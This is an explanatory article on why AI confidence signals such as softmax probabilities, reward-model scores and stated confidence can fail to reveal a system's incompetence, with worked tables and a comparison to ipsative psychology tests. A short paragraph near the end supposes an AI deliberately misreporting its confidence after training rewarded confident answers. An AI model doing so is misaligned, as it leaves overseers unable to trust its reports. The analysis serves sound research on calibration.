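# Self-assessment signals that cannot show an AI system's own incompetence

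## Background: how AI systems score their own work

Many AI systems attach a number to their output, and people read that number as a sign of how good the output is. Suppose engineers train an image classifier only on photographs of cats and dogs, and someone then gives it a photograph of an airplane. The classifier's last step produces two percentages, one for "cat" and one for "dog", that must add up to 100. It could return 95% cat and 5% dog, but it has no label for the correct answer, which is that the picture shows neither animal.

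Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a cat-and-dog classifier to criticize a popular safety check. Engineers treat a low value for the classifier's top percentage as a warning that the input is unlike the training data. A low value shows that the evidence for "cat" and the evidence for "dog" were nearly even. But the percentage doesn't measure whether the picture is of a cat or a dog at all, so an airplane that shares some feature separating cats from dogs will get a high percentage.

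A self-assessment signal is a number or statement that a system, or a part attached to it, produces and that people read as a sign of how well the system is doing. People usually want it to tell them the system's competence, meaning the probability that the system succeeds at a given kind of task, judged by a standard outside the system. A signal can show incompetence only if one of its possible readings means that the system fails at the task, and that reading appears when it is true. A signal is competence-blind if it reads the same for a system that can do the task and one that cannot.

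### The signals

The classifier gives each label a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. For example, logits of 2.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog" become 7.39 and 1.65, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Engineers who want one number for the whole prediction usually take the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, which is never below 0.5 when there are two labels.

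At each step, a language model gives a score called a logit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Longer answers tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.85, as *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. Both measures apply to the exact wording of an answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. A model can therefore give each of many wordings a low probability even though they all express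 the same answer.

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes the usual training method. People, or another AI model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Scores of 2.1 and 0.7 then predict that a judge would prefer the first response about 80% of the time. This prediction depends only on the gap of 1.4 between the scores. Two other kinds of reward model learn from a standard of correctness instead of comparisons. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and estimates the chance that the final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

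Measuring agreement between repeated samples requires no extra network. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, asking it the same question ten times can produce different answers. If seven of the ten are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", the agreement score is 0.7. For longer answers, researchers group the samples by meaning, often with a smaller model that checks whether two answers imply each other, and then measure how widely the samples spread over the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, is zero when all the samples mean the same thing.

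A user can also ask the model "How sure are you?" and get a written answer such as "80%". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, put hedging and refusing to answer in a neighbouring group, because readers also judge confidence from them. They also note that users and downstream programs see only the text, so these are the signals people rely on. But the model generates the "80%" token by token, like any other text. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use a hybrid method. They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" rather than a written reply. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, and other tokens share the rest, they divide 0.6 by the sum of the two, 0.8, to get a confidence of 0.75.

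A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model passes from layer to layer, rather than from its text. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the activations, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark. The probe in *No Answer Needed* (2025) reads the activations after the question and before the model has written any of its answer. Such a probe might give 0.9 for a question about the capital of France and 0.3 for one about the capital of an obscure duchy.

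The signals someone can use depend a good deal on their access to the model. Lin and colleagues explain that stated confidence and agreement across samples require only the model's text. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and probes require access to the model's internals, which users of closed commercial models do not have. Computing also affects the choice, since measuring agreement over ten samples takes about ten times as much as producing one answer, while a probe adds almost none.

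### What people use them for

The most direct use of a confidence score is to decide when the system should decline to answer. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.9, and the system answers only when its score reaches that threshold. If the score is informative, raising the threshold reduces the share of answers that are wrong, but the system also answers fewer questions.

A system can also pass a task on instead of declining it. In a cascade, a cheap model answers most questions and a signal determines which ones go to a stronger, more expensive model. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) distinguishes this from routing, where a program picks the model before any model has answered. Unlike a router, a cascade runs the cheap model even on questions it then passes on, and runs it several times if the signal is agreement between samples. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert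 Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) describes methods that send a question to a human expert when the model's confidence is low. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools, use confidence to decide whether to act, ask the user or stop. Low confidence can also trigger a document search before the model tries again.

AI systems also use scores to choose among drafts. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to one prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the user sees the response with the highest score.

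An alarm uses a monitoring program that compares a self-assessment signal with a threshold and alerts someone when the signal crosses it.

These uses place different requirements on a signal. Best-of-N requires only that the signal rank drafts of the same response correctly. If all eight drafts are wrong, the user still gets the one with the highest score. Declining, handing over and raising an alarm all depend on the score's absolute value. A threshold of 0.9 is useful only if 0.9 means roughly the same thing on today's questions as it did on the questions the operator used to choose it. A signal's success at picking drafts doesn't show that it will work for an alarm, though it is easy to reuse it that way.

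The remaining use is training, which is described here in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. For a language model, the policy is its probability distribution over possible responses. The reward is a numerical score for the system's actions, and it may come from a reward model, a program that checks the answer, or some other source. Training makes high-reward behaviour more likely.

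Most methods subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect in that situation, from the reward. The result is called the advantage. The baseline can come from a second network that predicts future reward, or from the average of other attempts at the same task. Suppose a model's four attempts at a problem earn 8, 5, 5 and 5. The first attempt has a baseline of 5, the average of the other three, so its advantage is +3 and training makes responses like it more likely. Each of the others has a baseline of 6, so its advantage is −1 and training makes responses like it less likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to reinforcement learning, states that the advantage measures how much better an action is than average, not how good it is in absolute terms.

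### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence signals on two properties, and the two come apart more easily than one might expect.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as knowing the average error rate versus knowing which answers are wrong.

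The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rank wrong answers higher.

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

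Here are ten answers from an imaginary system, six right and four wrong, with three signals that might accompany them.

| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
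| 7 | right | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Signal A has perfect calibration and no discrimination. It gives every answer a score of 0.60, and 60% of the answers are right, but the score can't distinguish the four wrong answers from the right ones. It is calibrated only because someone who knew the success rate set it to 0.60. If the same system faced harder questions and got one in ten right, Signal A would still give each answer 0.60.

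Signal B, by contrast, ranks every right answer above every wrong one but gives the four wrong answers 90% confidence. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) gives a two-answer example of the same problem, with a wrong answer at 0.9 and a right one at 0.99. AUROC doesn't measure this overconfidence because it depends only on order, so a model could raise all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same AUROC. Some researchers want a measure that ignores such shifts. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement between a handful of samples can take only a few values.

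Signal B's fault is much easier to repair than Signal A's. An engineer with a record of past answers, each marked right or wrong, can fit a correction that maps 0.99 to nearly 1 and 0.90 to nearly 0. This routine procedure is called recalibration. It cannot help with Signal A, which gives right and wrong answers the same reading, because any formula applied to that reading will also give them the same result. Recalibration works only if the record resembles the questions the system will receive in use. Lin and colleagues warn that for agents it often does not, because the later steps of a long task can look quite different from the earlier ones.

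Signal C is closer to a decent real signal. Of the five answers at 0.80, four are right; of the five at 0.40, two are. Keeping only the answers at 0.80 cuts the error rate from 40% to 20% but discards two of the six right answers. The share of right answers lost rises quickly as the target error rate gets stricter. In a simulated example with a well-calibrated signal and the same AUROC of 0.71, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding 52% of the right answers.

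## What makes a signal blind to competence

The calibration error and AUROC in the ten-answer table describe one system on one set of questions. Competence-blindness is a different fault, which appears only when someone compares two systems, or one system on two tasks, and finds the same readings for both.

### Competence and three grades of blindness

Judging competence requires a standard from outside the system. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The truck's software plans its route by adding up rewards, for example +1000 for arriving and −1000 for meeting the gang. A high expected reward doesn't show whether the truck is good enough. Someone, perhaps a dispatcher or the bakery's owner, has to set a standard, such as the acceptable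 share of damaged doughnuts. Competence also depends on the setting, since software that works on one road network may fail on a larger one.

A signal is competence-blind if the following holds for every reading it can give:

P(reading | the system can do the task) = P(reading | the system cannot do the task)

Suppose half the available systems can do a task and half cannot, and both groups report confidence above 0.9 on 70% of questions. A buyer who sees such a report still has even odds that the system is competent. Statisticians call a quantity like this ancillary, meaning that its distribution doesn't depend on what they want to estimate. In practice, blindness is a matter of degree and depends on which cases are compared. The percentage a cat-and-dog classifier gives its top answer may well distinguish a trained network from an untrained one that splits every photograph about evenly,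 yet be the same for photographs of dogs and airplanes.

The changes that could repair a blind signal depend on why it is blind. A signal is blind by form if the formula for its output removes information about competence, whatever the system has learned. The classifier's two percentages are blind in this way. More training on cats and dogs doesn't change the formula, so someone has to change the output itself.

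A signal is unanchored by training if it could vary with competence but the training loss does not fix its absolute level. Reward models trained on comparisons are an example, since adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change any comparison. Their scores can fall when all the responses are bad, and sometimes probably do, but the loss doesn't make any particular score mean "unacceptable".

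A signal is blind in practice if it can indicate failure, and may have been trained to, but doesn't in experiments. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models yes-or-no questions about their ability on six benchmarks, such as whether they could answer a question without the accompanying paragraph. They then compared pairs of models on questions where one said yes and the other said no. If the answers reflected each model's own ability, the one that said yes should have done better. It did only slightly better, and the advantage vanished once they allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard, but differed in how readily they said yes.

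The answers carried information about the questions, mostly the very easy and the impossible ones, but almost none about the particular model answering. Mathematics had looked like an exception because reasoning models were working out the problem before saying whether they could solve it, as Moran and Whiting noticed. A yes or no is a coarse measure and may understate the information available to the models. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier using surface features of the model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's final yes or no.

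### Why a threshold cannot restore the information

The case for blindness by form is a short argument:

1. The output formula gives the same result before and after some change to the raw scores, such as adding 5 to all of them.
2. The competent case and the incompetent case differ only by that change.
3. Both cases therefore give the same output.
4. Anything that someone computes from the output alone will also be the same in both cases.

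In symbols, let z be the raw scores, T the change and f the output formula. If f(T(z)) = f(z), then h(f(T(z))) = h(f(z)) for any function h. For example, h could be a threshold that turns the output into "alarm" or "no alarm", a recalibration, or a large neural network that takes only the output as its input. The argument also applies to distributions. If the incompetent system's scores have the same distribution as the competent system's scores after T is applied, the two systems' outputs have the same distribution.

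Four common operations satisfy the first premise. Each row below uses raw scores for three candidate answers from an imaginary strong system and an imaginary weak one. A higher raw score means a better answer.

| Operation | Change that it hides | Strong system | Weak system | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total, so that the results sum to one | Multiplying all scores by a positive number | 8, 6, 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.50, 0.375, 0.125 |
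| Subtract the mean | Adding a constant to all scores | 9, 8, 7 | 3, 2, 1 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Divide by the spread (the standard deviation) | Multiplying all scores by a positive number | 9, 6, 3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 3.67, 2.45, 1.22 |
| Replace by rank | Any change that keeps the order | 9, 8, 2 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |

Biologists face the sum-to-one problem when they sequence bacteria from the mouth, because the sequencing machine fixes the total number of readings per sample. *Optimizing the quality of clinical studies on oral microbiome* reproduces a figure in which two samples show identical proportions of two bacteria although the actual counts differ. *Compositional Data and Microbiota Analysis* concludes that researchers have to combine the proportions with another kind of measurement. Softmax also divides by a total, but it exponentiates first, so it hides a constant added to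 every logit.

An option's share of the probability also depends on the other options in the list. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, chooses from options that the caller supplies and returns a probability for each. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed the top-scoring correct option from lists that had several. On one benchmark, the average probability of the next correct option rose from 0.11 to 0.71, even though that option was no more correct than before.

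Many reinforcement learning methods compute an advantage by subtracting the mean score. Some also divide by the spread, which hides the scale of the scores as well as their level. Ranks discard even more information. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) measures what it calls relative confidence by showing a model pairs of questions and asking which it is more confident of answering. A chess-style rating system turns the choices into a strength for each question, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Averaging these strengths can show that a model is more confident in one domain than in another. But a model with low confidence in all its answers could make the same choices as one with high confidence in all of them, and would then get the same numbers.

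Jev's own confidence score shows what later processing can and can't do. According to *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026), it is the top probability, rescaled:

c = (top probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of options. With four options and a top probability of 0.70, the confidence score is 0.60. An even split gives 0, which means only that no option stood out, though it is easily misread as a sign that the model can't do the task. For a fixed number of options, the score is the top probability on a different scale and adds no information.

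Premise 2 is the most open to dispute because it is an empirical claim, whereas premise 1 is algebra that anyone can check for a given formula. Real failures often won't differ from real successes by exactly the hidden change. If a photograph of an airplane pulls both of the classifier's logits toward zero, the gap between them shrinks and the percentages move toward 50, which a threshold could detect. The argument therefore shows that no threshold on softmax confidence can catch a failure that appears only as a change in the level of the logits, but not that softmax confidence is useless for spotting errors.

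### Failure has to be among the outcomes

Normalization is not the whole problem, and raw scores are not necessarily safer, even though three of the four operations are forms of normalization. Xie and colleagues compared the raw probability of a model's answer with the same probability divided by the total for all the permitted answers. The normalized version was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones for every model and task they tried, with AUROC gains of 2.5% to 11% on classification tasks. The raw version also varies with how much probability goes to words that aren't answers, and that variation is mostly noise.

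A probability divided between "my answer is right" and "my answer is wrong" also sums to one, and adding a constant to both logits still changes nothing. The formula is the same as in the airplane example, but the two outcomes now describe whether the system is right. The gap between their logits therefore holds information about competence, and softmax preserves that gap. A system that is failing can return 0.1 for "right" and 0.9 for "wrong".

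A signal can show incompetence only if failure is one of its possible outcomes, or if some range of its values always means "this fails". A normalized signal can still meet this condition if its outcomes include failure. Removing normalization doesn't make up for leaving failure out. Reward model scores, for example, don't have to sum to a fixed total, but they still have no fixed zero point to mark failure.

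In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), the model writes several candidate answers, sees them again labeled A to D, and picks the best. One variant adds an option E, "None of the above", which the model can't return as its answer. The researchers use E's probability only as a warning. Suppose the four candidates have weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1 before normalization. Without E, the best candidate gets a probability of 0.5 whether it is excellent or merely the least bad of four wrong answers. If E has a weight of 2, its probability is 2/10, or 0.2. If E has a weight of 32, its probability is 32/40, or 0.8, even though the four candidates' weights are unchanged.

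Adding a failure option only removes blindness by form. The model still has to give that option a high probability when it is likely to fail. The models that Moran and Whiting tested could answer "no" to any question, but their answers barely helped predict which of two models would succeed.

### The calibrated classifier

Defenders of softmax confidence can rightly reply that a perfectly calibrated classifier's average confidence measures its competence on the data used for calibration, even without a failure option. Suppose such a classifier gives its top label 95% confidence on 600 photographs and 80% on another 400. Calibration means that it labels 570 of the first group and 320 of the second correctly, so its accuracy is 89%, the same as its average confidence. Accuracy and average confidence always match under perfect calibration because each group's accuracy equals its confidence.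 A two-label classifier that could do no better than guess would therefore have to assign 50% confidence to every photograph to stay calibrated.

The equality between average confidence and accuracy depends on the classifier and the set of photographs, though, and nothing in the softmax formula preserves it when the photographs change. If airplanes replaced a random half of the 1,000 photographs and got the same mix of 95s and 80s, average confidence would still be 89%, but accuracy would drop to about 44.5%, because every airplane is an error. If the whole set were airplanes, accuracy would be zero, and the top percentage for each photograph would still be at least 50.

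An engineer could recalibrate on the new mixture by mapping 0.95 to 0.475 and 0.80 to 0.40. The average score would then be right again until the share of airplanes changed, but the score would still be no lower for an airplane than for a dog. Recalibrating also requires a sample of the new photographs with correct labels, and the engineer can already measure accuracy from that sample without using the softmax score.

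Even small changes to the input can make a calibrated score unreliable. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added irrelevant options to the lists it gave to Jev. The top choice rarely changed, but a typical shift would move a probability of 0.70 to between 0.63 and 0.76, or to between 0.46 and 0.86 with 255 options. A threshold tuned on one list of options is therefore unreliable on another. Conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of labels with a guaranteed hit rate, relies on a similar assumption that new cases resemble the old ones.

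The system can change while the task stays the same. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained a small language model on a new task and tested it on four others before and after. At the highest of five learning rates, its average accuracy on the other tasks fell by 28 percentage points. A calibration record from before the update would no longer describe the model.

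### Faults that look similar

Overconfidence, a form of miscalibration, is the fault people most often confuse with competence-blindness. An overconfident system's confidence is too high, but it may still be higher when the system is more likely to be right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes questions at four levels of difficulty, set by how many years off an answer may be. On the hardest level, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, which was still too high. When answers could be 20 years off, average confidence was 80.5% and accuracy was 92.0%. Confidence changed too little with difficulty, so it was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Such a signal is not blind to competence, and recalibration could widen its range.

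A signal discriminates poorly if it fails to rank one system's answers, and it is competence-blind if it fails to show the system's level of performance. Either can occur without the other. For example, a reward model can be perfect for best-of-N sampling and still be competence-blind. Evaluations of AI agents have a similar problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of a ranking from that of the scores behind it, and points out that the scores are never more reliable than the ranking. It finds one collection of agent benchmarks too noisy to support any absolute scoring.

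The opposite case is a forecaster who always states the base rate, like Signal A in the ten-answer table. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, this forecaster says "30%" every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) says in its discussion of Jev that calibration is a property of groups of predictions and doesn't guarantee any single answer.

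Whether this forecaster is competence-blind depends on who updates the number. If an engineer measures two AI systems and sets one to always print 0.90 and the other to always print 0.20, a buyer can see which system is better, though neither number helps with any single answer. But as with Signal A, neither number changes when the task gets harder, until someone measures the systems again.

Some language models behave like this forecaster, but without the right base rate. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and GPT models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each mark. Each model's ratings stayed close to their average, with averages of 60.1, 87.9 and 76.5 and standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points. Claude's confidence had no relation to the size of its errors. For Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.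 The researchers left the confidence ratings out of their analysis.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found much the same in a test of six models on judging an author's age. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88.0, with a standard deviation of 5.2, and had no significant correlation with being right. According to the study, this null result should not be read as good calibration, since confidence that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything. Across the six models, stated confidence was a much better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct.

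Deliberate misreporting requires a system that has the information that it will fail but outputs something different, perhaps because training rewarded confident answers. The remedy is to change the incentives or look for that information inside the system. A signal that is blind by form is a different problem, because the system has no honest reading to withhold.

### Ipsative scores in psychology

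Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests decades ago. Many tests ask people to rate statements such as "I stay calm" on a scale, and job applicants can give themselves top marks. A forced-choice test asks which of two or three statements fits best. Traditional scoring counts how often a person picks the statements belonging to each trait. Everyone makes the same number of choices, so everyone's counts add up to the same total.

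Raymond Cattell coined the word "ipsative" for such scores in 1944, from the Latin for "self". Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love all three and the other dreads them all. The scores are meaningful within each person but can be very misleading when used to compare people. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, shows this with invented scores for ten graduate students on four attributes. One student has 58, 67, 63 and 50, and another has 50, 39, 44 and 50. To make the scores ipsative, Clemans shifts each student's four numbers by a constant so that they add up to 100. The stronger student's first score drops from 58 to 23.5, below the weaker student's, which drops from 50 to 29.2. All ten students started with the same score on the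 fourth attribute, but after the shift their scores varied more on that attribute than on any other.

Psychologists disagree about whether better statistical methods can recover people's trait levels from comparative judgments. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (Bürkner, 2022) describes the main candidate, the Thurstonian model. In this model, each statement has a utility for each person, equal to the person's level on a trait times a loading (how strongly the statement reflects the trait), plus noise. The person picks the statement with the higher utility, so the choice depends only on the difference between the utilities.

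Suppose a person must choose between "I am organized" and "I enjoy company", each with a loading of 0.8. The expected difference is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for someone at +1 on both traits and −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 for someone at −1 on both, so the choice can't be used to distinguish them. If the second statement is replaced with "I avoid company", which has a loading of −0.8, the differences become +1.6 and −1.6, and the choice reveals the person's level. "I avoid company" serves as a failure option because it gives a person who is low on both traits something true to pick. Unequal loadings also help, but less. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.5, the differences are +0.4 and −0.4.

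Job applicants tend to avoid unflattering statements whether or not they are true, so test designers pair statements that sound equally attractive. Those statements mostly point in the same direction, which hides a person's overall level. In *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) simulated tests of 5 to 30 traits and compared each simulated person's true average across all traits with the estimated average. Under traditional scoring, everyone had the same estimated average, so it could not identify people who were low on every trait. With the Thurstonian model and statements pointing the same way, the correlation between true and estimated averages never rose above 0.85, even with 30 traits and unusually strong loadings. With realistic loadings, the margin of error on a single trait for an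 average person covered at least 63% of the population.

*A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* attributes ipsative scores to poor modelling rather than to the format. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) likewise relies on a Thurstonian model to score language models on a forced-choice personality test. Jansen and Schulze (2023), in *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, are much more critical and conclude that the usual practice of presenting statements in blocks biases the results. The algebra suggests that better modelling solves the problem only for some tests. A model can weight the comparisons better than a simple count does, but if the loadings are equal and point the same way, the comparisons contain no information about level.

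Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *It's All Relative*, found similar evidence in data from real tests. They combined 49 samples of people who had taken both a forced-choice test and an ordinary rating test. Most of the forced-choice tests were partly ipsative. Modern scoring reduced the problem but removed it only when some blocks mixed more and less flattering statements. The less ipsative tests measured personality better, but may also have been easier to fake.

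## Softmax confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, and the proof takes one line. Adding *c* to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, and that factor cancels:

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^c · e^(zᵢ) / (e^c · Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives the logits (2, 0, 0), (12, 10, 10) and (−8, −10, −10) for three photographs. Softmax returns the same percentages for all three photographs, while other formulas applied to the same logits give very different values for each.

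| Logits | Softmax | Separate sigmoids | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 | 2 | −2.24 |
| 12, 10, 10 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | all above 0.9999 | 12 | −12.24 |
| −8, −10, −10 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | all below 0.001 | −8 | 7.76 |

A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns each logit into a probability independently of the others. It gives the same result as a softmax between the label and a "not this label" option whose logit is always zero. Because that zero is fixed, the level of the logits matters, and all three probabilities can be low at once, which would mean that no label fits. But if every training photograph shows exactly one of the three things, the network is never trained on a case where all three outputs should be low, and an airplane may still get a high score for "cat".

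### Confidence far from the training data

An unfamiliar photograph could still lower softmax confidence by drawing the logits closer together. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a large family of networks the opposite happens once the input is far enough away. These networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The proof has four steps:

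1. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear inside each one.
2. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many of them, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there.
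3. In that last region, the logit for label *k* is α·sₖ + aₖ, where sₖ is a slope and aₖ a constant. The gap between labels *k* and *l* is α(sₖ − sₗ) + (aₖ − aₗ), which grows without limit unless the slopes are exactly equal.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the probability of the label with the steepest slope tends to 1.

With two labels, slopes of 0.5 and 0.3, and equal constants, the gap between the logits is 2 at α = 10 and confidence is 0.88. At α = 50, the gap is 10 and confidence is 0.99995. Dividing every logit by a fixed "temperature", a common way to recalibrate a classifier, only slows the rise. This fault differs from shift invariance because the gaps between logits change, and confidence rises in response to the unfamiliar input.

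Hein and colleagues measured how far images of random noise must be scaled up before a network gives 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Training the CIFAR-10 network to give equal probability to every category on noise raised the multiplier to 45.3. The same training left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

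The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values can't. When the researchers forced the multiplied noise back into the valid range, though, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of it. The theorem also depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples, give nearly even probabilities far from the data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, prevents the effect by keeping the logits bounded. Language models generally include a similar step.

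### Why softmax does better on real images

Softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar inputs, because they do not always push it up. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) cites AUROCs from 75% to 99% across datasets and networks. AUROC here measures how well the score ranks familiar images above unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers above wrong ones. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically added only 1 to 5 points.

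Their explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter. A network trained on digits learns to respond to the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. A picture of a shoe contains few of those strokes, and rarely in the usual combinations, so it tends to produce weaker activations in the final layer, which shrink the logits toward zero. Halving the logits from (6, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) lowers the top probability from 0.995 to 0.91. In the two-dimensional diagrams people often use to show softmax failing, the network has no features to extract, so this filtering never develops.

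The final layer's weights matter too. Each label has a list of weights, which the network multiplies by the activations to get that label's logit. Training tends to point these lists in evenly spread directions, leaving a large low-confidence zone between them. When Pearce and colleagues fixed the directions in advance and trained networks on three digits, every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only networks with evenly spread or freely learned directions were good at detecting pictures of clothing. In another test, they gave a digit classifier roughly 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The highest-confidence patterns were noisy, but all had features that resembled digits.

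For many real images, failures differ from successes by more than a shared shift, so softmax confidence retains some information about them. But shoes and digits are an easy comparison. Pearce and colleagues say that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data, and that their results have no bearing on calibration. In their detection tests, networks with ordinary training averaged 88.4%. They attributed 4.2 points of the shortfall to unfamiliar images landing in regions of high confidence, an estimate that includes the effect of ambiguous training images, and 7.4 points to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same final-layer activations. Networks first trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, averaged 99.5% on a separate set of tasks.

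### Which label fits, and whether any does

Feature overlap is also central to Li and colleagues' case against this whole family of methods. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. A detector that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network computes its logits from the same features, so no formula applied to the logits can recover a difference that the features lack.

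The mismatch between which label fits and whether any does, as in Li and colleagues' cat-and-dog example, can make scores too low for familiar images and too high for unfamiliar ones. A photograph that shows several objects has several reasonable labels, so it gets low confidence even though the training data contains many like it. When Li and colleagues tried to separate such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROCs were only about 0.6. In another test, they applied thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images to 14 ImageNet-trained models. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, whether the score was softmax confidence, the largest logit, energy or the spread of the probabilities.

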